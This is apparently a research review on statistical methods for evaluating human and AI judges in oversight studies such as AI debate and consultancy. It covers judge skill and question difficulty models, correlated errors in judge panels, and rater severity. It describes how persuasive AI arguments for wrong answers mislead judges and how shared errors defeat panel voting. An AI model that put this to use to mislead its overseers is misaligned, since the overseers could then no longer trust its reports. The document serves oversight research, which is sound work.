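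Measuring one judge's improvement takes as many judgments as measuring how much AI help benefits one judge. Comparing 20 early judgments with 20 late ones again gives a standard error of 0.79 logits, which is more than most judges are likely to improve. The average improvement of 20 judges would have a standard error of about 0.18. Most studies should therefore estimate one average learning curve rather than one for each judge.

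How much judges learn probably depends on whether anyone tells them the right answers. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed earlier experiments in which an AI advised people. Combining human and AI tended to help more in studies where participants were told the outcomes. When the AI explained its advice, people and AI together did better than either alone if participants got feedback, but worse than the better of the two if they didn't. The studies with and without feedback may have differed in other ways, and the finding on feedback alone is tentative.

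Oversight researchers with an answer key can tell judges whether they were right, and the judges may learn from this to spot bad arguments. Judges in real oversight may never find out whether they were right, so a study with feedback could overestimate how good they will become.

### What the difficulty belongs to

Everyone who gets an exam question reads the same words, but the judges in Rahman and colleagues' debates could question the debaters over three rounds, so two people who judged the same claim read different transcripts. One judge might have asked the question that exposed the false argument, while the other never thought of it. The claim's difficulty is then an average over all the debates it might have produced.

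In consultancy, the side the expert takes matters even more. Across both groups of judges, accuracy was 84% when the consultant argued for the right answer and 37% when it argued for the wrong one. The difference is 2.2 logits, more than twice the standard deviation of question difficulty in Recchia and colleagues' data. A model with one difficulty per claim would assign a claim a high difficulty just because its consultants happened to argue for the wrong side. Researchers know which side each consultant took, so they can account for it by adding one term to the model.

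The quality of a particular transcript is harder to allow for. We could add a term for it:

logit(p) = θ − (b + u)

Here u is how much harder a transcript is than the average one on the same question. If only one judge sees each transcript, a wrong decision could come from a misleading transcript or from bad luck, and we can't tell which from the data. Ignoring u makes judges look more alike than they are. Suppose the difficulty of transcripts on the same question has a standard deviation of 1 logit. A judge whose skill is 2 logits above the question's difficulty would be right 88% of the time on an average transcript, but 84% over all of them. A judge 2 logits below would be right 12% of the time on an average transcript, but 16% over all of them.

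Researchers can measure u by saving the transcripts and showing each one to several people. With 40 questions, three debates on each and four judges per debate, they would need 480 judgments, about as many debate judgments as Rahman and colleagues collected. But people who read a saved debate can't ask their own questions, so this method measures a slightly different protocol and would miss any skill judges have in asking good questions.

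A question can also be hard to answer but easy to judge. Participants in the puzzle experiment took about a minute and a half to put six objects in order, but checking someone else's order against the five clues should take much less time. The reverse happens when a question has a simple answer and an expert defends a wrong one with a long, plausible argument. Michael and colleagues selected questions that people got wrong after a quick look at the story. This selection measures how hard the questions are to answer under time pressure, but how hard they are to judge also depends on the arguments the judge hears.

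In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) studied judging difficulty by itself. They used 1,600 news article summaries that eight people and 17 small open-weight AI models had rated from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They fitted a many-facet Rasch model separately to the human and AI ratings. The model predicts each rating from the summary's quality, the rater's severity, how hard it is to score highly on that criterion, and the thresholds between one rating and the next.

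Cong and colleagues then measured how far the actual ratings of each summary were from the predicted ones, and called the average distance "residual hardness". If the model predicts a 4 from each of four raters and they give 2, 4, 5 and 5, the residual hardness is 1. This measure separates bad summaries from summaries that are hard to judge, because an obviously bad summary that everyone gives a 1, as the model predicts, has a residual hardness of 0.

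People and AI models agreed moderately on which summaries were good (correlation 0.37) but hardly at all on which ratings were hard (0.15). When Cong and colleagues used only the three human experts and the seven largest AI models, the rank correlation was 0.69 for quality and 0.09 for hardness. The AI models had more trouble than people judging consistency (whether a summary is faithful to its article) and less trouble judging coherence.

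The average rating from eight people, or from three experts, is a noisy measure of how hard a case is, which lowers the measured correlation with the AI models. The true correlation is therefore probably higher than 0.15, but the results are still a reason not to use AI judges to estimate which cases human judges will find hard.

Residual hardness also can't replace the difficulty in a Rasch model of right and wrong answers. It measures how unpredictable the ratings are, not how often they are wrong. If a false argument fooled every rater in the same way, the ratings would be easy to predict, so residual hardness would be close to zero.

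## What happens when judges share the same errors

When a false argument fools every judge in the same way, the judges agree with one another. Without an answer key, an annotator model has only that agreement to go on, so it can mistake a shared error for the truth. The Dawid-Skene model rules this out by assuming conditional independence: once we know the true answer, one judge's verdict tells us nothing more about another's. For two judges who accept or reject AI answers, this means

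P(both accept a wrong answer) = P(first accepts it) × P(second accepts it)

If two judges each accept 30% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, both should accept 9% of them. If the same arguments fool both judges, they could both accept as many as 30%.

Item-response models assume less, because all the judges can do badly on a hard question as long as one judge's failure on it doesn't make another's more likely.

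*Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) points out that when people label texts, conditional independence essentially requires their errors to come from mistakes or inattention, not from biases related to what the text says. Accidentally clicking the wrong button meets this requirement. But judges in oversight studies often read the same argument, written by an AI model to persuade them. They also share many intuitions about what sounds plausible, and may check the argument with the same search engine or AI assistant. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, for example, every judge saw an AI model's answer to each question.

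### Three judges who are fooled together

Suppose five judges accept or reject AI answers, half of which are correct. Three of them are misled by the same arguments, so they are all wrong on the same 30% of questions and right on the rest. The other two are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

The three judges that share errors always agree, so they always form the majority. Expectation-maximisation starts from the majority vote and estimates that they are right nearly 100% of the time, although their true accuracy is 70%. The other two judges are each right 80% of the time, but each agrees with the three on only 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of questions, so the model estimates their accuracy at 62%. The better judges therefore get much lower estimates, and more questions would only reduce the statistical uncertainty around these wrong estimates.

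The model then accepts whatever the three say. The table shows how often they are actually right, depending on how the other two vote.

| Votes of the other two judges | Share of questions | Model's probability that the three are right | How often the three are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree with the three | 46% | nearly 100% | 97% |
| One agrees | 32% | nearly 100% | 70% |
| Neither agrees | 22% | nearly 100% | 13% |

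A careful researcher could notice that the model is wrong, because it predicts that the other two judges will agree with each other on 53% of questions and they agree on 68%. But the researcher couldn't tell from the votes what the problem is. The three judges might share their errors, or they might always be right while the other two are each 62% accurate and tend to make the same mistakes. Both explanations predict exactly the same votes.

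With an answer key, raw accuracy ranks the judges correctly, with 70% for each of the three and 80% for each of the others. Even ten questions with known answers give a 97% chance of seeing the three make at least one mistake, which is enough to show that they aren't infallible. Ranking the judges takes more questions. A study needs about 290 with known answers to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between a judge with 70% accuracy and one with 80%.

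Counting judges' votes separately is unsafe when they share errors, even if each judge's accuracy is known. In a vote weighted by the logit of accuracy, the three judges who share errors have a combined weight of 2.54, and the other two have 2.77. The two therefore win whenever they both disagree with the three, and the panel is right 86% of the time. If we add a fourth judge who shares the group's errors, the group's combined weight rises to 3.39. The group then wins every vote, and the panel's accuracy falls back to 70%. Counting the whole group as one judge avoids this, but the researcher has to know which judges belong to it.

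### People who pick the same wrong suspect

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had thought guilty. The 369 participants, recruited online, each read one debate and decided who did it. About 52% were right.

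Among the 242 people who also explained their decision, accuracy was 72% on the easiest story, 66% and 51% on the next two, and 29% on the hardest. The published counts imply that about 19 of 65 people were right on the hardest story. Random guessing would produce a result this low less than one time in a thousand. Most of these judges chose the same wrong suspect.

On a question that most judges get wrong, a larger panel does worse. If each judge has a 29% chance of being right, a majority of five judges is right 15% of the time, and a majority of 25 only about 1% of the time. Without an answer key, a Dawid-Skene model would probably label an innocent suspect guilty in such a case and lower its accuracy estimates for the judges who answered correctly.

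The judges' explanations for another story, about a stolen necklace, suggest how such errors arise. Of the 34 judges who relied mainly on physical evidence, 29 were right, compared with only 2 of the 13 who focused on who had the opportunity to steal it. Many of those 13 had noticed the same irrelevant detail, a suspect's large pockets. When several judges notice the same misleading clue, their verdicts are not independent evidence.

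In this study, asking judges about their confidence or experience did not help identify the reliable ones. Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. People who had judged or taken part in debates were no more accurate than others. Those very familiar with detective stories were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those with little familiarity (p = 0.048), but this is one of several comparisons and could easily be due to chance. Carro and colleagues had found that confident judges were somewhat more accurate after a debate, so whether confidence is a useful guide probably depends on the questions.

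The style of argument also shifted judges' choices in a common direction, by an average of 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it (p = 0.002).

Liu and colleagues report that judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. But the study used only four stories, and this debater always spoke first in two of them and always second in the other two. The difference could therefore come from speaking order or from two of the stories being easier.

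The overall accuracy of 52% is also less certain than you would expect with 369 judges, because the study used only four stories. Its standard error would be 2.6 percentage points if all the judgments were independent, but it is nearly 10 points if we treat the four stories as a sample of those the study might have used. Adding more judges on the same four stories would barely reduce this larger error.

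### Panels of AI models that are unanimously wrong

Few studies have enough people judging the same questions to measure how often human judges share errors. Researchers have measured this for panels of AI judges, and the results are discouraging.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine AI models from seven developers how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one implied the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. Unanimous verdicts from nine equally accurate but independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time.

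The majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation where the judges kept their individual error rates but erred independently. Differences in question difficulty explained only 7% of this gap, or 13.5% with a finer measure. In Kohli's tests, the Dawid-Skene model and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap, even when the weights came from the correct answers.

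A common way to express the loss is the effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges whose errors have an average correlation of 0.21 count as about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as fewer than five.

The ten judges with this correlation come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which used five small open-weight models, each with two different prompts, to compare pairs of responses. The researchers also tested six leading models. Three of these, from different developers (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5), were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they counted as only 1.4 independent judges. Adjusting for difficulty across all six leading models hardly changed the correlation. However, the researchers measured difficulty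 by how the small models did, and the questions that are hard for small models may not be the ones that are hard for the best models.

The Dawid-Skene model gives the same probability to any two questions on which the judges voted identically, so it can't separate right from wrong among unanimous verdicts for the same answer. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, studied AI panels whose majority votes were wrong between 19% and 37% of the time on five benchmarks. To look for signs of error beyond the votes, they calculated a risk score for each verdict from the probabilities the judges gave and, where they had the data, from how much those probabilities changed when the two responses swapped places or the instructions changed.

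On questions with identical votes, the risk score was higher for a wrong verdict than for a right one 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In one case, every judge on the panel chose a response that the human rater had rejected. The risk score was high because the judges' probabilities changed a lot when the order of the responses changed.

The score can help a developer decide which unanimous verdicts to check, but Ba and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. If a false argument fools all the judges however it is presented, their answers will be confident and stable, and the score won't reveal the error.

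### What a small set of known answers can do

Checking judges' verdicts against known answers can reveal shared errors that comparing the judges with each other would miss. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) proposes using a small set of labelled questions to adjust the panel's stated probabilities rather than to pick the best judges. For example, if verdicts the panel gives with 99% confidence are right only 85% of the time on the labelled questions, the adjustment lowers that confidence to about 85%.

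The main measure is log-loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.69. On a benchmark with 104 AI judges, the full panel reached 0.01 with 75 labelled examples, while the five most accurate judges needed more than 300. The adjustment began to work well at about 30 examples. On another benchmark, with 38 judges, the Dawid-Skene model scored 1.68 before the adjustment, much worse than always saying 50%, and 0.014 after it.

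These results look too good. A verdict on the wrong side of 50% adds at least 0.69 to the total, so a log-loss of 0.014 means that at most 2% of verdicts were wrong. Before the adjustment, the same model was right on only 71% of the pairs. Rescaling a single score can make a panel less overconfident, but it shouldn't normally cut the error rate from 29% to 2%. It could if the data nearly always recorded the better response in the same position, because the adjustment could then learn to favour that position regardless of the judges' verdicts. Until someone explains the discrepancy, it isn't safe to assume that 30 or 75 labels are enough for a real study.

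The paper's argument for keeping weak judges doesn't depend on these figures. A judge who is right 30% of the time is as informative as one who is right 70% of the time, because we can reverse the first judge's votes. But we need questions with known answers to find out how often a judge is right, and the judge has to be wrong just as often on the new questions. Li's proofs also assume that the judges err independently.

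Hossain and colleagues used 100 human-labelled examples per data set to choose between plain majority voting and methods that allow for shared errors. The procedure selected majority voting on all eight new data sets they tried. So even when labelled examples show that a panel's agreement is weak evidence, a more complicated voting method may not be worthwhile.

For some purposes, shared errors do little harm once we know the judges' error rates. Suppose a developer only wants to know what share of an AI model's answers are correct, and a judge accepts 70% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If the judge accepts 54% of a new batch, the share of correct answers is

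(0.54 − 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.30) = 60%

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that this kind of correction doesn't require independent judges, while the Dawid-Skene model does. Averaging the result over several judges who tend to make the same errors is still correct, but hardly more precise than using one of them. The correction can fail if the judges' error rates differ between the labelled questions and the new ones, for example because the labelled questions are easier.

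It isn't clear how far the results for AI panels apply to people. AI models learn from overlapping data and similar training methods, so they may share more errors than people do. Kohli's estimates are consistent with this, with an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators and 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. But the answer key in those tests was the majority vote of 100 people. If most of them made the same mistake, that mistake counted as the right answer, so the comparison probably makes people look more independent than they are.

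The detective stories show that people's errors can be strongly correlated on some questions, but not how often this happens in oversight generally. Researchers could find out by having many people judge the same saved debates and checking their judgments against an answer key.

### A shared error looks like a hard question

Even with an answer key, an item-response model can treat shared errors as question difficulty. If nearly everyone gets a question wrong, the model assigns it a high difficulty. With the average judge's skill set at zero, the detective story with 72% accuracy has a difficulty of −0.94 logits and the one with 29% has a difficulty of 0.90. The estimates don't show that the judges were drawn to the same wrong suspect.

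In the earlier example, the misleading questions fool only some of the five judges. Suppose all five answer the same questions, and we fit a Rasch model with one difficulty for the misleading questions and another for the rest.

| | Misleading questions (30%) | Other questions (70%) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three judges: actual accuracy | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| Each of the three judges: Rasch model | 24% | 90% | 70% |
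| Each of the other two: actual accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Each of the other two: Rasch model | 44% | 96% | 80% |

The model ranks the judges correctly because its ranking follows the raw scores in a balanced design. But it treats the misleading questions as hard for everyone, and badly underestimates how well two of the judges do on them. A developer who relied on the model wouldn't know that these two judges are the ones to consult on such questions. Comparing the predictions with the actual results would reveal the problem here, but it wouldn't if all five judges had been fooled, because no judge would have done better than the model predicted.

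A question that most judges get wrong can reasonably be called difficult, but skill then measures only how a judge compares with the others in the study. If everyone uses an AI assistant that makes the same mistakes, the model's difficulty estimates for the affected questions rise and nobody's skill estimate falls. Raw accuracy counts these errors in full, but researchers who adjust for difficulty will excuse them, even though each would still give a wrong training signal.

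To find out whether the assistant is causing the shared errors, the researchers need some judges to answer the same questions without it. They can then estimate each question's difficulty separately for judges with and without the assistant, as they can for sceptics and other judges when a claim is harder for sceptics.

### Disagreement that is not error

So far, every question has had a right answer, even if nobody knew it. But when people choose between two AI responses or rate how harmful a request is, there may be no single right answer. In those cases, a low reliability score may mean that a judge is careless or just holds a minority view.

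Suppose ten people compare pairs of responses. On half of the pairs, they all have the same preference. On the other half, eight prefer blunt responses and two prefer tactful ones. Everyone reports their real preference 90% of the time and mistakenly reports the opposite 10% of the time. The two dissenters agree with the majority on about 90% of the first half and 10% of the second, or 50% overall. A model that measures reliability by agreement would treat them as if they were answering at random and give their votes almost no weight.

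Asking the same question twice can distinguish a dissenter from someone who answers by flipping a coin. Each dissenter would repeat their answer on 82% of questions, as would the other eight people, compared with 50% for the person flipping a coin.

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to two collections of human ratings of AI responses and of requests to AI systems. Some people gave the same item very different ratings. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. A developer can learn little about a person's values from such ratings. Inconsistency was common in both collections and not limited to a few bad raters.

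Removing inconsistent raters reduces noise, but it also shifts the results. In the harm ratings, the more consistent half of the raters scored requests as about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves reward models.

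Repeating questions also can't show how people interpret them. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, so each can answer consistently while they still disagree. If the developer meant only one of these, clearer instructions would solve the problem, but no reliability score can show which person understood the question as intended.

The Dawid-Skene model cannot represent any of this because it assumes each item has one true label. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) makes this objection about safety ratings of chatbot conversations, where dozens of people rated each conversation and their disagreement was part of what the researchers wanted to record. With data like these, a developer can keep the whole spread of ratings instead of estimating one answer. If the developer needs a single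 verdict, someone should read the dissenters' explanations before a model gives their ratings less weight.

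## Whether the estimates change what a study concludes

Estimating skill, difficulty or severity takes extra work and often extra judgments, so it is only worth doing if it could change a conclusion. Most researchers want to know which protocol is better, how good some AI outputs are, or which judge to trust with which question. The case for making these estimates is different for each of those goals.

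### Which protocol is better

Suppose researchers test debate on five questions and consultancy on five others, with 50 judges answering each question. If the debate questions happen to be easier, debate will look better than it is. Having 50 judges per question doesn't correct this, because they all face the same few questions.

Researchers who assign whole classes or clinics to a treatment have the same problem. They allow for it with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the number of observations a study needs. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula

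design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgments per question and ρ is the correlation between two judgments of the same question. With 50 judgments per question and a correlation of 0.1, it is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 500 judgments carry as much information as about 85 independent ones. A correlation of 0.1 is realistic because it is roughly what we would see if judges were right 80% of the time and questions varied in difficulty as much as they did in Recchia and colleagues' study.

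At 80% accuracy, the difference between the two protocols has a standard error of 8.7 percentage points, but researchers who treat the judgments as independent would calculate 3.6. If the protocols were equally good, these researchers would find a statistically significant difference 42% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

Recruiting more judges barely reduces the problem. Even an unlimited number of judges on the same ten questions would count as only 100 independent judgments. Spreading the 500 judgments over 100 questions, with five on each, would reduce the design effect to 1.4. Having only four detective stories was therefore a serious limitation of the study by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues. Michael and colleagues' model had no term for the question, but their data averaged only 1.45 human debates per question, so a correlation of 0.1 would widen their standard error by only about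 2%.

Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. In a memory experiment, researchers might average each participant's score over a list of words and compare the averages under two conditions. The result generalises to other people, but it may not hold for other words. Clark (1973), in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, criticised psychologists for treating the words in their experiments as if no others existed. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation among people or among words, but not both, gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

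The modern remedy is a model with crossed random effects, which treats both the judges and the questions as samples from larger populations. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, set out such models for numerical responses. For right-or-wrong judgments, the main terms become

logit(p) = β₀ + βc + (u + vc) + (w + xc)

Here c is 0.5 for debate and −0.5 for consultancy, so β is the average benefit of debate in logits. The judge's general skill is u, and v is how much more that judge benefits from debate than the average judge does. The question's easiness is w, and x is how much more debate helps on that question than on the average question. Statisticians call the judge and question effects crossed because each judge answers several questions and each question goes to several judges.

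Researchers can remove most of the error caused by differences in question difficulty before fitting any model by using every question under both protocols. A question's easiness then raises both averages equally and cancels out when we subtract one from the other. As Judd and colleagues explain, the variance of w, the question's easiness, no longer contributes to the standard error of the difference. The variance of x still does, because debate may help more on some questions than on others.

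*Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives a formula for medical trials in which whole clinics switch treatments partway through. With questions in place of clinics, it becomes

design effect = 1 + (m/2 − 1)ρ − (m/2)η

Here η is the correlation between a judgment under debate and a judgment under consultancy on the same question. If η is 0.08, only slightly below ρ, the design effect is 1 + 2.4 − 2.0 = 1.4. The 500 judgments then count as about 357 independent judgments, and the standard error falls from 8.7 points to 4.2. Ten questions used under both protocols are as informative as 100 questions used under one protocol each.

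A judge who has seen a question under debate can't judge it afresh under consultancy, but researchers can counterbalance the assignments. Half of the judges get questions 1 to 5 with debate and 6 to 10 with consultancy, and the other half get the reverse. Each judge works under both protocols and each question appears under both, so differences in general skill and question difficulty cancel out. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants* provides methods for calculating how many judges and questions such a study needs.

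Researchers who fit judge skill and question easiness also need to include x in the model. If they leave it out, they assume that debate helps equally on every question, which would produce false positives about 12% of the time in the counterbalanced example. A similar omission probably explains why Recchia and colleagues found a significant effect on confidence with their model but not with their t-test.

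In a balanced study, a model mainly changes the uncertainty around the estimated benefit of debate and hardly changes the estimate itself. This can still affect whether a borderline result counts as significant, but researchers can gain more by using more questions and testing each one under both protocols.

### How good the rated outputs are

Some raters score the same AI output lower than others do. This severity is different from inaccuracy. A rater who takes one point off every summary still ranks them correctly, and random scoring may produce an ordinary average score.

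The many-facet Rasch model, which Cong and colleagues used to study hard-to-judge summaries, estimates severity along with the quality of the outputs. It describes the choice between each rating k and the one below it:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = q − d − λ − t(k)

Here q is the quality of the output, d is how hard it is to score well on the criterion (such as accuracy or coherence), and λ is the rater's severity. The threshold t(k) is how hard it is to get a rating of k instead of k − 1. If q − d − t(k) is 1 for the rating "good", a rater of average severity is 2.7 times as likely to choose "good" as the rating below it, "fair". A rater with a severity of 1 is equally likely to choose either rating.

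A rater's severity can change which system looks better if different people rate different systems. Suppose system X averages 5.5 from a lenient rater and system Y averages 5.0 from a harsh one. If the harsh rater gives 0.8 points less on outputs both have rated, Y is probably better than X by 0.3 points.

In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) applied the model to 6,312 human ratings released by OpenAI. Fifteen trained raters gave summaries of 639 news articles scores from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence, and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including AI models trained in different ways, human writers, and a program that copied each article's first three sentences.

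The study's version of the model gives each rater their own thresholds, so it can also detect raters who avoid the ends of the scale. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, number 10, also kept to the middle of the scale far more than the others.

The corrections changed the ranking. By average rating, T5 was the best AI model, followed by a model trained on human-written summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After the corrections, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that severe raters, including rater 10, had scored the leading feedback model.

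The change in order is weak evidence that rater severity distorted the original ranking. The paper shows the sizes of the corrections only in charts and doesn't test whether the change could be due to chance. Most raters also scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh rater should have lowered every source's average by a similar amount. Correcting for severity in a design this close to balanced would normally leave the order almost unchanged.

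The new ranking that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish report may come from how they fitted the model. They couldn't estimate a joint model with a term for each source, so they fitted 19 separate models. Separate models have separate zero points unless something links them, as do two groups of judges who share no questions, and the paper doesn't describe such a link. They call their analysis a proof of concept, and the ranking needs confirmation from a joint model before anyone relies on it.

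Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, had much more data. GIM is a benchmark from Meta with 820 reasoning problems. Five AI judges scored the answers of 53 test-takers, nearly all of them AI models at particular settings, such as a high or low limit on how long the model can think. Patel and colleagues converted each score, a number between 0 and 1, into a logit y and fitted

y = a(θ − b) + γ + noise

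This is the two-parameter model with an extra term γ for the judge's leniency. The most lenient judge was 1.10 logits above the harshest. But when the researchers fitted a separate model to each judge's scores, the resulting rankings of the test-takers were almost identical, with an average rank correlation of 0.996.

The two results are compatible because every judge scored every test-taker, so a lenient judge raises everyone's scores without changing their order. The table shows what happens if a researcher uses only one of the judges to score a new model and compares that score with the published results.

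| Judge | Leniency (score logits) | Average error in estimated ability, ignoring leniency | Average error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.56 | +0.36 | +0.04 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.49 | +0.32 | +0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.30 | −0.15 | +0.02 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | −0.54 | −0.35 | −0.05 |

An error of 0.36 logits matters on a leaderboard that spans just over three. Claude 4.6 Opus at its medium setting came 16th, with an estimated ability of 0.76. If the most lenient judge had scored only this entry, without any correction for leniency, the estimate would have been about 1.12, enough for 10th place. But every judge scored every entry, so the correction made little difference to the published order, and the average raw scores correlated with the estimated abilities at about 0.99.

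The close agreement among the judges doesn't show that they were right, since all five were AI models and may share errors.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) compared AI and human judges, registering the main hypotheses and tests before collecting the data. Twelve AI models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which uses a scale from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below them, a spread of 219 points. But their scores correlated almost equally with the human scores, at 0.50 and 0.53. All twelve correlations fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so one could not tell from them how much the models differed in severity.

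Trained people may differ much less in severity. On four sets of English essays, the two human raters' average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, while the highest and lowest AI judges' averages differed by 15% to 33%. Correcting for severity may therefore matter less in a study with well-trained human raters than in one with AI judges or casual online workers.

Sunkavalli also tested whether correcting for severity would change which AI judge looked best. The test estimated each judge's severity on half of the Brazilian essays, subtracted it from that judge's scores on the other half, and then ranked the judges by agreement with the human scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest swap involved a difference of 0.029, well below the 0.107 needed for statistical significance. Because the test could not reliably detect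 differences smaller than that threshold, small changes in the ranking remain possible.

Severity had a much larger effect on decisions that depended on a fixed pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on their human scores but failed on those from Amazon's Nova Lite. Correcting the model's average severity using 100 essays with human scores reduced this to 10%, but the model then passed another 16% of essays that human raters had failed. The correction removed most of the severity, but the model still misclassified about a quarter of the essays because its scores were inaccurate in other ways.

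A developer who tracks an AI system's quality over time can also mistake a change of judge for a change in the system. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 as the judge, the average score on the same essays fell by 133 points. If a developer had made that switch between two rounds of testing, the system would have seemed to get much worse. Rescoring 100 of the earlier essays with the new judge would reveal that the scoring had changed.

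### Which judge to trust with which question

To choose a judge for a particular question, a developer has to predict how well each candidate will do on it. The fair way to test a statistical model's predictions is to hold out some judgments, fit the model to the rest, and check how well it predicts the held-out ones. Adding terms to a model nearly always improves its fit to the data used to fit it, so a good fit to that data is no evidence that the model can help choose a judge.

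The model also has to beat simpler predictions:

| Prediction based on | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | All judges and questions are alike |
| Each judge's raw accuracy | Judges differ but questions don't |
| A random effect for each judge | The same, with shrinkage toward the average |
| Judge skill and question difficulty (Rasch model) | The best judge is best on every question |
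| Judge skill in each subject, and question difficulty | Different judges may be best on different subjects |

Including a judge-only model in the comparison separates the benefit of shrinkage from the benefit of modelling difficulty. If a judge has been right 18 times out of 18, raw accuracy predicts that the judge will never make a mistake, so log-loss becomes infinite at the first one. Almost any model with shrinkage would therefore beat raw accuracy on log-loss, even if its difficulty estimates were useless. Using the squared difference between the prediction and the result avoids the infinite penalty, but researchers should still include the judge-only model.

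Even if the Rasch model predicts the hidden judgments best, it can't help match judges to questions, because the same judge ranks highest under it for every question. Sending law questions to one judge and medical questions to another is justified only if the model with a separate skill for each subject predicts better than the Rasch model.

Researchers should also hide all the judgments on some questions, rather than single judgments at random. If they hide single judgments, other judges' results on the same question show how hard it is, and a developer who needs a judge for a new question doesn't have those results. When all the judgments on a question are hidden, the Rasch model has to treat the question as average, so it can predict better than the judge-only model only by estimating skill more fairly. In a balanced study it can hardly do that, because both models rank the judges by their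 raw scores.

Modelling judges will probably improve predictions only slightly. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time on average, their skills have a variance of 0.2, and each has made 20 earlier judgments. Predicting 80% for everyone gives a log-loss of about 0.50, and using the estimated skills reduces it by about 0.006. A study would need around 2,500 judgments hidden from the model to have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement at statistical significance. Cross-validation hides a different part of the data each time, so every judgment can serve as a test, but Rahman and colleagues had only 448 debates.

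Larger differences are easier to detect. If we already knew the chances of being right in the earlier law and medicine example (79% and 43%), about 200 hidden judgments would be enough to show that these percentages predict better than the 61% average. Researchers who want to match judges to questions should therefore look for a few large differences, such as professional training.

No published oversight study with human judges seems to have run this test. The closest results come from Riedl and Rosas on reasoning problems and Han and colleagues on dental X-rays. In both studies, a richer model predicted unseen answers better, but neither was about choosing a judge.

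Sunkavalli's calibration was also tested on essays it hadn't used. Correcting each AI judge's severity with 100 human-scored essays reduced its typical error on those essays from 191 points to 160, averaged across judges. This is good evidence for correcting severity in that setting, but it doesn't show which judge to use for which essay.

Recchia and colleagues' balanced study has 5,088 judgments, probably enough to compare a judge-only model's predictions with those based on overall accuracy. But the judges' scores varied no more than expected by chance, so knowing the judge would probably barely improve predictions. The study covered law, surgery and Lojban, so someone could also use its data to test whether separate skills for each subject predict any better.

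### What a study should publish

These tests require each rater's individual judgments. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could reanalyse OpenAI's ratings only because each rating included the rater's identity. The Brazilian essay collection has one human score per essay and doesn't identify the raters, so Sunkavalli couldn't estimate how severe each human rater was.

Judd and colleagues' models need a file with one row per judgment. For an oversight study, each row should contain the verdict, the correct answer if there is one, and the following:

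| Information | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| A code for the judge | Estimate skill or severity, and allow for repeated judgments by one person |
| A code for the question | Estimate difficulty and check how much the judges overlap |
| The protocol and, in consultancy, the side the expert took | Compare protocols without mistaking a wrong consultant for a hard question |
| A code for the transcript | Separate a misleading debate from a hard question |
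| The position in the judge's sequence | Test for learning and tiredness |
| The exact version of any AI judge, debater or assistant | Tell a change in the AI model from a change in the judges |

The codes can be random numbers, so the researchers don't have to reveal who the judges were. Each judge should have the same code throughout the study, including in any practice round or second wave.

The researchers also need to say how they assigned questions to judges. Other researchers can safely treat all the judges as draws from one population if the assignment was random, but not if judges chose their own questions or the best judges got the hardest ones. The data file should also include abandoned sessions and excluded judges, with the reason for each, since judges may give up more often on hard questions.

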